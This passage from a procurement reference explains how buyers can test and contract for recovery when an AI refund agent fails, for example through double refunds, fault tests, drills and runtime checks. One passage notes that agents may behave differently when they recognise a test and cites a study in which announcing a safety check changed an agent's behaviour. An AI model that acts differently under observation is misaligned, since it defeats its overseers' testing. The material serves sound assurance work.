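AIUC-1 requires three written failure plans, each with named owners, for security breaches, harmful outputs that cause significant customer harm, and hallucinations that cause substantial financial loss. The suggested steps include freezing the system and telling customers. An agent that issues the same refund twice doesn't clearly fall under any of these plans, because the error involves no break-in, offensive output or made-up information. The standard also doesn't call for the vendor to rehearse the plans.

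The logging requirement is more useful for repair. Vendors must keep records that support incident investigations, and they may also log the details and result of every tool call. Staff could use such a log to list the refunds that need checking. But if a reply was lost, the log would contain no result, so staff would still have to ask the payment company.

AIUC-1 therefore earns evidence grade 1 on recovery. Its security tests, which this grade does not cover, are considerably more demanding than anything ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 requires for an agent.

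AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its own standard. The company recommends recurring tests of recovery, and tests of whether staff can pause an agent or bring it to a safe state. It also suggests tracking how long it takes to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile mistaken actions. Such measured tests would bring AIUC-1 close to grade 3. In the meantime, a buyer could ask the vendor to add lost payment replies to its risk taxonomy so that the customer-defined test covers them, though AIUC would have to accept that a payment counts as an "output".

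### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify.

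AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is reasonable for losses that the insurance covers. But if a policy excluded duplicate payments, or had a deductible larger than the retailer's $7,200 monthly loss, AIUC would pay nothing when its tests missed them. An insurer can also respond to risk by raising its prices instead of improving its tests.

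AIUC itself says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

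*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A SOC 2 report that includes availability could show that the vendor can restore its servers, and AIUC-1 could show that its agent resists attacks. A vendor could pass both without anyone testing what happens if the connection fails during a refund.

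### The Agent Reliability Profile's limited claim

In their September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues ask for a claim about one deployment, with stated limits. They write its scope as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment, and the other letters stand for its autonomy tier, domain, permitted actions, prohibited actions and controls. The retailer might fill them in like this:

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
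|---|---|
| T, autonomy tier | T3: pays up to $200 alone and refers other cases to staff |
| O, domain | Missing-parcel refunds on orders from the past year |
| A⁺, permitted actions | Read orders, apply the rules, pay refunds, update the order, write to the customer |
| A⁻, prohibited actions | Change permissions, create other agents |
| C, controls | The $200 cap, an action ledger, one idempotency key per parcel, a tested off switch |

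The retailer then claims only that the agent works reliably within these limits. Each entry gives a tester a way to prove the claim wrong. For example, if the agent's login allows it to change permissions, the claim fails even if the agent has never changed any.

A Profile also has floors, which are minimum results the agent must meet however good its average is. Suppose the agent handles 997 of 1,000 test refunds correctly and pays the other three customers twice without leaving a record. Its average is 99.7 per cent, but if one of the floors is "no unrecorded payments", the retailer can't issue the Profile. One floor in the draft's worked example of a coding agent is that no tool may end up in a state from which it can't be recovered.

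Galdon Clavell and colleagues also distrust averages, so they grade a model by its worst result. When they tested whether GPT-4-0314 would leak email addresses, it behaved well under a simple request but failed almost completely under the hardest test. An average would have hidden both results, whereas their method gave the model an E on a scale from A to E.

A Profile lasts for a fixed period, which is one month in both of the draft's worked examples, or until something important changes. Changes that normally void it include:

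- a new domain or a more consequential type of action;
- the removal of a critical control;
- a change of model, or of the software around it, that could alter the behaviour the testers saw.

If the agent runs on a platform that hosts many agents, it may also rely on a separate Profile for the platform. When that Profile becomes void, so do the Profiles of all agents that depend on it. A void Profile doesn't stop the agent, so the retailer has to decide whether refunds should continue during the retest.

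### Three levels, with the weakest part setting the overall level

The amount of evidence behind a Profile depends on its level.

| Level | What happens | What the retailer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Someone compiles the retailer's documents and settings, and nothing runs | This is what we think we have deployed |
| 2, validated | The retailer tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
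| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | The same, confirmed by someone else |

Even at Level 1, if a policy permits the agent only to read a database but its login also allows changes, the Profile has to record the conflict.

Each of the four parts (tier, domain, actions and controls) has its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

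Suppose an outside assessor has tested which actions the refund agent can take, so that part is at Level 3. The retailer has tested the domain and the controls itself, which puts both at Level 2. For the autonomy tier, it has only a policy that staff will take over when the agent asks, which is Level 1. The headline level is min{1, 2, 3, 2} = 1. An average would give 2, even though nobody has tested the human fallback.

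Tests at Levels 2 and 3 include tool, data and network failures, outdated or inconsistent data, delayed handovers, and situations in which the agent must pause safely or recover. Reports should include how often recovery succeeded and how long the agent took to reach safety. A Profile at these levels can therefore provide grade 3 evidence.

It won't always do so, because Hsu and colleagues leave the exact scenarios, the number of runs and most of the minimum results to each test plan. A tester could simulate a network failure by cutting off the order database and never test what happens when a payment reply is lost. The draft requires a record of what the tests did and didn't cover, which may be the most useful part of the file for assessing recovery.

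### How demanding a test was and who ran it

Level 2 adds a test to Level 1, and Level 3 only changes who runs that test. A buyer who hears that evidence is "independent" may wrongly assume that the test was also demanding.

Suppose an independent auditor reads the refund vendor's plan for payments made in error, confirms that a manager approved it, and interviews the person in charge. Her opinion is correct, but the retailer still doesn't know whether a lost reply leads to a second payment in 1% of cases or 50%.

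The vendor has also run 300 test refunds with lost replies on the retailer's configuration, and reports that nine customers were paid twice and that its staff took two days to find them all. The result is self-reported, but it gives the retailer a double-refund rate of 3 per cent, or about two a month at the earlier example's 60 lost replies. The vendor has little reason to invent an unflattering number, and its test is far more informative about recovery than the independent audit of the plan.

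Suppose instead the vendor reports, in good faith, 300 tests and no double refunds. Its engineers meant to block the payment company's reply, but their script blocked the request. No money moved on the first attempt, so the retry was harmless and every test passed.

An outside auditor compares one month of the payment company's records with the retailer's orders, without injecting any faults, and finds 11 customers who were paid twice. This is at most grade 2 evidence because it comes from past operations and not from a stated fault, but the retailer learns more from it than from the vendor's 300 tests.

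An independent check of a fault test needn't be expensive. The assessor could watch a few runs, confirm in the payment company's records that money moved before the reply was lost, and check that the vendor counted every run. Checking even one run this way would have exposed the faulty script.

### What the Eticas mapping adds

The Eticas taxonomy, published in July 2026 by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, divides AI risks into 70 kinds, with a separate category for agents, and maps them to 18 outside frameworks. According to the paper, the major regulations leave a gap because they were written before companies began to deploy agents. Direct coverage of agents therefore comes mostly from purpose-built frameworks such as AIUC-1.

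A mapping shows that two documents address the same risk, but not how much proof either one requires. For example, leakage of personal data is an exact match for a control in AIUC-1 and a narrow match for one paragraph of the EU's AI Act, but a buyer can't learn from either match whether anyone has run a test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make this criticism themselves, noting that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and that almost all of them only list risks.

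Their method keeps an empty slot in the record for any failure that the taxonomy lists but nobody has designed a test for, which would help with recovery. A vendor's test report could similarly include the line "payment reply lost: not tested". However, Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its scoring thresholds private, so another firm could use its categories but not reproduce its grades.

### SAFR's check before each action

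Certificates and Profiles describe an agent as it was when someone examined it. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed checking every action an agent takes. It developed the framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with financial institutions and technology companies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* explains that agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene.

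Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders. Before an action goes ahead, software checks the agent's identity and authority, and the institution's controls and risk thresholds. It can send the action to a person for review, and it records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

Such a checkpoint would be a natural place for the refund agent's action ledger, since every payment request would pass through it. It could block a second $120 refund for the same parcel, but only if it looked up earlier refunds. If it checked only the agent's identity, its authority and the $200 limit, it would approve both payments. It would record that it had approved a refund, but not whether the customer had received the money, so someone would still have to reconcile the records. The retailer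 would also need to know whether the agent stops or carries on unchecked if the checkpoint fails.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says institutions would keep records to support accountability and remediation when an action's outcome differs from what they intended. Keeping such records gets evidence grade 1 because it doesn't show that anyone has tried to use them to repair anything. The firm also notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so banks don't have to adopt it.

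Hsu and colleagues see their Profile and runtime controls such as SAFR as two halves of one mechanism. The Profile states an agent's limits in a form that outsiders can examine, and the runtime software enforces them. When that software detects a change or a breach, it can also trigger a retest.

### Cost, adoption and comparison between firms

Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be inexpensive, Level 3 to cost more and benchmarking to cost the most, but they give no prices. The one-month validity period could make even cheap tests a burden. A company with 30 agents at Level 2 would need 360 rounds of testing a year, so it would have to automate nearly all of them. The draft's plan for introducing Profiles includes measuring the effort they take and stopping if they are too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

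Companies are already using AIUC-1. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine announced its certification in November and called itself the first agentic financial operations platform to earn it. The accounting firm Sensiba became an accredited assessor the same month (Sensiba, 2026). This shows that vendors and auditors see a market for the certificate, but not that certified agents fail less often. AIUC's insurance claims might eventually provide some evidence on whether they do, if the company publishes them.

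The Profile is at a much earlier stage. Its worked examples are illustrations, and the first planned step is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Nobody has settled who qualifies as an independent assessor, so a buyer who wanted Level 3 evidence today would have to choose and vet one. The draft is written for financial services. Hsu and colleagues say the approach could work in other fields, but experts in each field would have to define its domains.

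Firms can't compare their results from Levels 2 and 3, because each firm tests in its own environment. If two retailers test the same refund agent, one might find no double refunds in 300 tests and the other might find 12. The second retailer may have configured the agent badly, or its payment company may ignore idempotency keys. To allow comparison, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark, in which an independent assessor runs each agent in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. A good benchmark result wouldn't raise a Profile's level, because the shared environment differs from the one the agent will work in.

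A retailer choosing a vendor may not need that benchmark, because it mainly wants to know how the competing products would behave with its own payment company and order database. If it has narrowed the choice to two vendors, it can test both with the same 300 lost replies in its own test environment and compare the results. The main obstacle is that both vendors would have to give it test access before it signs a contract.

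## Evidence a buyer could demand

A retailer that does get test access can use the documents it already holds to decide what to test. The table gives this reference's own grades for the most that each instrument can show about each recovery step, from 0 (nothing about recovery) to 3 (measured results under stated faults).

| Instrument | Notice | Stop | Fall back | Repair | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
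| NIST AI framework with its Generative AI Profile | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2* | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 | 2* | 0 | 2* | 2* |
| SOC 2 Type 2 with availability and processing integrity | 2* | 2* | 2* | 2* | 2* |
| AI-CAIQ questionnaire | 1–2 | 1–2* | 1–2* | 1–2* | 1–2* |
| Health sector questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1* | 0 |
| Health sector tests and contract terms | 2* | 2 | 2 | 2* | 2* |
| GovAI FactSheet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
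| AIUC-1 | 1 | 1* | 0 | 1* | 0 |
| Agent Reliability Profile, Levels 2 and 3 (draft) | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |

A star marks a grade that covers only some failures, such as security incidents or lost data, so a double refund might not count. A range means the grade depends on what the buyer or tester requires.

Repair is the weakest step, because every grade above 0 in that column carries a star or depends on the test plan. A vendor could collect every finished document in the table without showing that it has ever found and recovered a payment its agent sent by mistake.

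Combining documents doesn't close this gap. The Cloud Security Alliance compared AIUC-1 with its own AI Controls Matrix and found 104 controls that AIUC-1 doesn't cover. Of these, 97 concern general infrastructure, including business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. But SOC 2 continuity tests mostly cover servers and data, not mistaken payments.

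Only the draft Profile reaches grade 3, so none of the finished instruments requires results that are measured under stated faults and that a buyer could compare between vendors.

### Five questions that need more than a yes

| Step | Question | Document | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | How long did your last three failures run before anyone noticed, and who noticed first? | Incident review | "We monitor around the clock", or an uptime figure |
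| Stop | When you last halted this agent under load, when did its last payment leave? | Timed stop drill | A drill on an idle system |
| Fall back | How many waiting cases can staff clear in an hour, and can they see which payments the agent has already sent? | Handover drill | "There is always a human in the loop" |
| Repair | How do you find out whether an interrupted refund reached the customer, and how often did your tests end in a second payment? | Reconciliation record and fault-test report | "Our requests are idempotent", or "we can roll back" |
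| Resume | What did you check before you last gave an agent its permissions back, and who decided? | Restoration record | Only the time when the server came back |

The questions and warning signs are original to this reference. A buyer that already uses the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ could add them to the questionnaire's justification and evidence section, alongside the self-assessment questions.

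Vendors that consider these documents confidential can ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement. They have little reason to send nothing, because the buyer needs counts and times, not prompts or source code. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract requires both sides to keep security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, for a suggested five years after the contract ends. It also lets the buyer use outside auditors on the same terms. An incident review may expose another customer's losses, so the vendor could remove names and amounts and leave the timeline.

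### A fault-test report for the refund agent

Jarmak, who writes about coding agents, recommends stating the claim before causing any fault. The claim names the fault, what the system must protect, what should happen next and which measurements determine the result. For the refund agent, it might read, "When the payment company pays but its reply is lost, the customer receives no second refund, and the software retrieves the payment's true status within ten minutes." A vendor that has committed to this claim can't later call an hour-long recovery a success.

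Jarmak then interrupts the work at five points around each outside action. The table applies these interruptions to a refund. The last row and the numbers of runs come from this reference, not Jarmak.

| Where the fault strikes | Correct recovery | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software sends the request | Sends it once after restarting | 30 |
| After sending, before the payment company pays | Finds no refund and sends the request again with the same key | 30 |
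| After payment, before the reply arrives | Finds the refund and doesn't pay again | 300 |
| After the reply arrives, before the ledger saves it | Finds the refund and doesn't pay again | 30 |
| After the ledger saves the result | Recognises that the work is done | 30 |
| While reading the order history, which shrinks from 46 orders to 20 with no warning | Fetches the missing orders or blocks the payment | 30 |

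The lost reply gets the most runs because the retailer expects that fault every month. The report should state how long each fault lasts and whether it also affects a retry, since a fault that clears by the second attempt is a much easier test. If each run takes three minutes, including the wait for a timeout, all 450 take less than a day of machine time.

A good report also shows that the test worked. Jarmak compares the results with a run that has no fault, and with a deliberately weak version of the software that starts again from the first step. The weak version should pay twice when the reply is blocked. If it doesn't, the fault is in the wrong place. This check would have exposed the faulty script in the earlier example, which blocked the request instead of the reply. The test software must also not give the agent's software information it wouldn't have in real life, such as confirmation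 that the first payment went through.

The vendor shouldn't reduce the results to a pass rate. In one of Jarmak's demonstrations, a program crashed just after sending a code-hosting service a request to merge a change. The unprotected version sent the request again after restarting and reported success. The protected version sent it only once, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. A count of completed jobs would make the unprotected version look better.

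The refund report should therefore count four outcomes separately: paid once, paid twice, never paid, and passed to staff. Suppose after 300 lost replies the agent pays 288 customers exactly once, pays nobody twice, and passes 12 cases to staff. At 60 lost replies a month, staff would get two or three cases, which is about 15 minutes of work. That is a good result, even though the completion rate is only 96 per cent.

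Finally, the report needs to list the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, timeouts, retry rules and the number of refunds in progress at once. Without these, the retailer can't tell whether the vendor tested the product it is selling.

### What a clean result proves

As the calculation for NIST's MEASURE 2.6 showed, an agent can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. After *n* independent runs without a double payment, the highest true rate, *p*, that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

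*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

The table turns this into money for a retailer with 60 lost replies a month and refunds of $120.

| Runs with no double payment | The true rate could still be | Double payments a month at that rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 57 | $6,840 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5.7 | $684 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6 | $72 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 | $7 |

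Going from 30 runs to 300 lowers the worst plausible loss by about $610 a month. Going to 3,000 lowers it by only another $65, so this retailer can reasonably stop at 300, but a company whose agent sends $50,000 payments should run more.

The first row resembles a real case. Jarmak reports a recovery test that passed all 13 of its checks, all of them on a single interrupted run, and concludes only that the system behaved correctly in that trial. A buyer who read "13 of 13 recovery checks passed" in a sales document could easily mistake it for 13 successful recoveries.

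One double payment in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. A retailer that wants to allow one double payment and still rule out rates above 1 per cent needs about 473 runs. It should choose its rule before anyone sees the results. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENT-RISK*, a study of changes to agents already running. They approved a change only if 95 per cent limits on harm and on task success met thresholds they had declared in advance.

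The buyer should ask for every batch of test runs, including those the vendor abandoned. Otherwise the vendor can repeat the test and submit only its best batch. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 300 runs has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, and a vendor that runs ten batches has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such batch.

### Why varied runs are worth more

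The arithmetic assumes independent runs drawn from the refunds the agent will actually handle. Suppose that one refund in ten goes to a gift card, and that for gift cards the software wrongly creates a new key on every retry. A lost reply then always leads to a second payment. The vendor could repeat one credit-card refund 300 times, or 30,000 times, and never find the fault. Thirty refunds drawn at random from real orders would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one gift card:

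1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Most tests fall between these extremes, with several scenarios and several repeats of each. Survey statisticians use a formula for grouped data that gives a rough idea of how many independent runs such a test is worth:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For 30 scenarios with ten repeats each, the formula gives 300 if ρ is 0, about 55 if it is 0.5, and 30 if it is 1. If every run passes, ρ can't be estimated because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is then to count only the 30 scenarios, which puts the limit at 9.5 per cent.

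Repeating a test is useful because an agent may handle the same case differently each time. Jarmak also recommends causing several faults in a row without resetting the system in between, since queues and unfinished work can build up. Jarmak cites a benchmark of data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed as failures accumulated.

A vendor that knows the scenarios in advance can tune its product to them. The retailer can make this harder by drawing scenarios from its own past orders, keeping some of them secret, and counting payments in the payment company's records. It should also avoid customer names such as "Test User", because an agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would with customers. When Zhao and colleagues announced a safety check in an agent's prompt, the agent aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from records of unannounced runs. They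 used small open-weight models in a test environment, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

### Records from drills and real incidents

A fault test shows what the software does, but the retailer needs five other records to judge the people and procedures around it. Examples without a named source are original to this reference.

The reconciliation record follows one interrupted refund from start to finish:

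| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Ledger saves the order number, $120, the key and "in flight" |
| 10:02:12 | Software sends the request |
| 10:02:42 | No reply; software blocks other refunds for this parcel |
| 10:03:00 | Payment company reports a refund under that key, paid at 10:02:13 |
| 10:03:01 | Ledger marks the refund complete and stores the payment company's reference |
| 10:03:05 | Agent tells the customer |

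The retailer can look up the reference in its own account with the payment company. It should also ask for a case where the lookup failed, since that is when a person has to take over.

A transcript of the agent's conversation is weak evidence of what the agent did. Jarmak points out that two similar messages in a transcript could mean two payments, or one payment recorded twice. AIUC warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, because it may not match the steps the model took. AIUC instead recommends records of tool calls and their results, the permissions the agent used, and any human approvals.

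For the stop drill, the vendor should halt the agent during a busy hour. Suppose staff give the order at 14:00:00. The software blocks new payment requests at 14:00:35, but four are already in the queue, and the last of those payments goes out at 14:01:10. By 14:09, staff have established what happened to all four. The vendor could truthfully report a stop of 35 seconds, 70 seconds or nine minutes, so the record should include all three times.

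In the handover drill, two employees receive 20 waiting cases, including three that the agent has already paid. The record shows how long they took to open each case, how long they needed to decide correctly, and whether they paid any of the three again. Three cases are too few to estimate how often staff would pay a case twice, but a single repeat payment suggests that the screen leaves out something they need.

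The drill should begin with half-finished work. Zhao and colleagues had one agent take over another's task. The second agent caused harm in 11.5 per cent of runs in the real handover, about 11.8 per cent when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's work, and 17.8 per cent when it started clean. The clean start overstated the harm in this case, but it could equally hide a problem, such as a payment still in progress.

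The restoration record covers the return to service. In the earlier server crash, the vendor restored the database at 16:00 and met its targets. A full record would continue:

- By 16:35, staff have obtained the payment company's list and added the 30 missing refunds to the database.
- By 16:50, they have confirmed that the $200 limit and the agent's other permissions are still in place.
- By 17:30, the agent has handled ten refunds under supervision, and a named manager has given it back its permission to pay.

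The server was down for 80 minutes, but the agent was unavailable for 2 hours and 50 minutes. The permissions check matters because an update can reset security settings to their defaults, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns. Before reversing payments in bulk, staff should review the list of customers the script would charge. Jarmak cites research on cloud incidents in which the attempted recovery, not the original fault, caused the serious damage.

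The incident review needs to state when the failure began, not only when the first alert came. Suppose an agent starts producing duplicates at 09:00 on Monday, the accounts department asks about them at 11:00 on Wednesday, staff stop the agent at 11:20, and customers are told at 15:00 on Friday. Detection took 50 hours, stopping the agent took another 20 minutes, and customers were told 102 hours after the failure began. A vendor that measures from detection can report "contained in 20 minutes" and leave out the 50 hours when the failure went unnoticed.

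AIUC suggests that each review also record the source of the failure, how it was discovered, its consequences, the configuration and the corrective action. It also suggests including near misses, which are useful when a vendor has had few real incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* ask auditors to confirm that internal findings lead to remediation plans with deadlines, and to check whether past reports led to change requests to the provider. A buyer can apply the same test to the vendor's incidents. If three reviews in a row attribute the failure to human error and lead to no changes, the vendor is probably not learning from them.

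### Contract terms and retesting

Evidence from before the sale goes out of date, so the contract has to keep it current.

| Term | What the refund contract could require | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Any event in which the agent causes financial loss, harms a customer or acts without authority | AIUC, shortened |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for planned updates and 72 hours for security patches, with a right to delay or reject them | Health Sector Coordinating Council |
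| Retesting | New fault tests after a change of model, tool, prompt, permission or retry rule, and at least once a year | Triggers from AIUC and the Council; fault tests are this reference's own |
| Logs | Full records during an incident; the action ledger at any time | Incident logs from the Council; ledger access is this reference's own |
| Drills | One stop and handover drill a year, at 30 days' notice | Adapted from the Council's audit right and joint exercises |
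| Failed tests | A fix within 30 days, or the retailer may leave without penalty | Deadline from the Council's audit clause; exit right is this reference's own |
| Losses | The vendor repays duplicate refunds, outside any cap on its liability | This reference's own |
| Exit | Data within 30 days and 40 hours of help, plus a list of every refund still open | Data and help from the Council; the list is this reference's own |

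AIUC's definition of an incident includes financial loss, so a double refund would count even if nobody broke in and the agent stayed within its permissions.

The term on losses fills a gap in the Council's sample contract, which lifts the cap on the vendor's liability for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence and privacy violations, but not for mistaken payments. The retailer's $7,200 monthly loss would probably count towards the cap, if the retailer could recover the money at all.

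How much retesting a change justifies depends on what has changed, though vendors may say that retesting after every change is excessive. Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 recorded runs with the same inputs and random settings. The original model reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none. The old records could no longer show what the agent would do, although the new model wasn't necessarily worse. A new model therefore justifies the full set of 450 runs.

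A narrower change may need much less testing. Zhao and colleagues also studied a rule that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. From 7,200 recorded runs, they could conclude only that the harm rate under one version of this rule would be between 10.0 and 45.1 per cent. They then reran only the runs that the rule would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the system, and estimated a rate of 15.8 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent in live tests. For the two versions they studied, these reruns used 15 per cent of the agent calls that full live tests took.

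If the retailer lowers the agent's limit from $200 to $100, the vendor could rerun only the tests of refunds above $100. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment if the vendor can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. For an urgent security patch, 30 test runs, each with a lost reply, would take 90 minutes and catch any gross failure before the update goes live.

Savings like these depend on what the vendor logs. When Zhao and colleagues removed the timing of harm from their records, they could no longer tell whether harm had come before or after the agent was stopped, and the lowest harm rate they could guarantee for a stopping rule rose from 6.4 to 15.9 per cent. The refund ledger should therefore record the time of each payment as well as the daily total.

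A model provider's advance notice of a new version helps the retailer only if the vendor passes it on, so the contract should require the vendor to do so promptly. The Council suggests that buyers also require notice when the vendor changes its own suppliers.

### Who should run which tests

Vendors can reasonably object that they can't test each customer's set-up. A vendor with 500 customers would need 225,000 runs for every new model instead of 450. But different faults need different numbers of runs.

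Rare timing faults are mostly in the vendor's software. Finding them takes hundreds of runs, but the vendor can do these once, on a standard set-up, and share the report with every customer. Mistakes in one customer's configuration tend to cause failures much more often, so they take fewer runs to find. If the retailer's payment company ignores keys and half of all lost replies lead to a second payment, ten runs with a lost reply have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The retailer could therefore accept the vendor's 300 runs for rare faults and add 30 varied runs of its own. This split is the reference's own proposal.

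AIUC makes a similar division. It wants model providers to supply consistent disclosures and change notices, backed by pooled assurance, in which many customers rely on one shared assessment. Each institution would still test the model as configured for its own use. AIUC sells assurance, so it has an interest in buyers relying on shared assessments, but its proposal limits that reliance by requiring each institution to do its own testing.

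For its 30 runs, the retailer needs a sandbox (a test copy of the agent that can't touch real money) and a way to block the payment company's replies. If the payment company offers a test mode, a small program between the two systems can pass requests through and drop the replies. Test modes don't always behave like the live service, so the retailer could then buy ten cheap items with company cards, refund them through the live agent with the replies blocked, and check the card statements.

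Retailers that use the same vendor and payment company could share the testing. Ten retailers, each running 30 different scenarios, would produce 300 runs. The combined figure is valid only if their set-ups are very similar. A retailer with its own retry rules should rely mainly on its own 30 runs and treat the other 270 as background.

The retailer can't hand some jobs to the vendor, such as the nightly comparison of payments with orders. It also has to staff the handover drill itself, since a drill with the vendor's employees wouldn't test the retailer's own staff.

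### Small buyers and low-risk purchases

A shop that spends $300 a month is unlikely to negotiate any of these terms. It can still ask whether the vendor has a fault-test report for its standard set-up, which would take the vendor little effort to send. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises buyers to call existing customers, and the shop can ask them what happened the last time the product failed. It can also choose a payment company that supports keys and lookups.

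The shop's best option may be to give the agent less authority. If the vendor can't show what happens after a lost reply, the agent can prepare refunds and an employee can send them. If the payment company can hold refunds for a day, the shop can check for duplicates each evening before the money leaves. Both options take time, but neither depends on the vendor's evidence.

Many purchases don't need the full request. The Council advises small and rural organisations to focus on essential baseline questions, and its low-risk category covers tools whose errors users can easily detect and correct. The short version below, which is original to this reference, suits a tool that can't send, pay, delete or change anything by itself, such as one that drafts replies or searches a policy manual.

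1. If the tool gives a wrong or incomplete answer, who will see it before anyone acts on it?
2. How would staff do this work for a day without the tool?
3. What was your last serious failure, and how long did it take you to notice?
4. How will you tell us before the tool gains the ability to act on its own?

A buyer can check some of the answers in a half-hour trial. The buyer gives the tool a document with half its pages missing, sees whether it mentions the gap, then switches the tool off and asks staff to finish the job. The buyer should put the fourth question in writing, because vendors can add new abilities through routine updates. If an update lets the drafting tool send its own emails, the buyer should ask all the questions again before turning that feature on.
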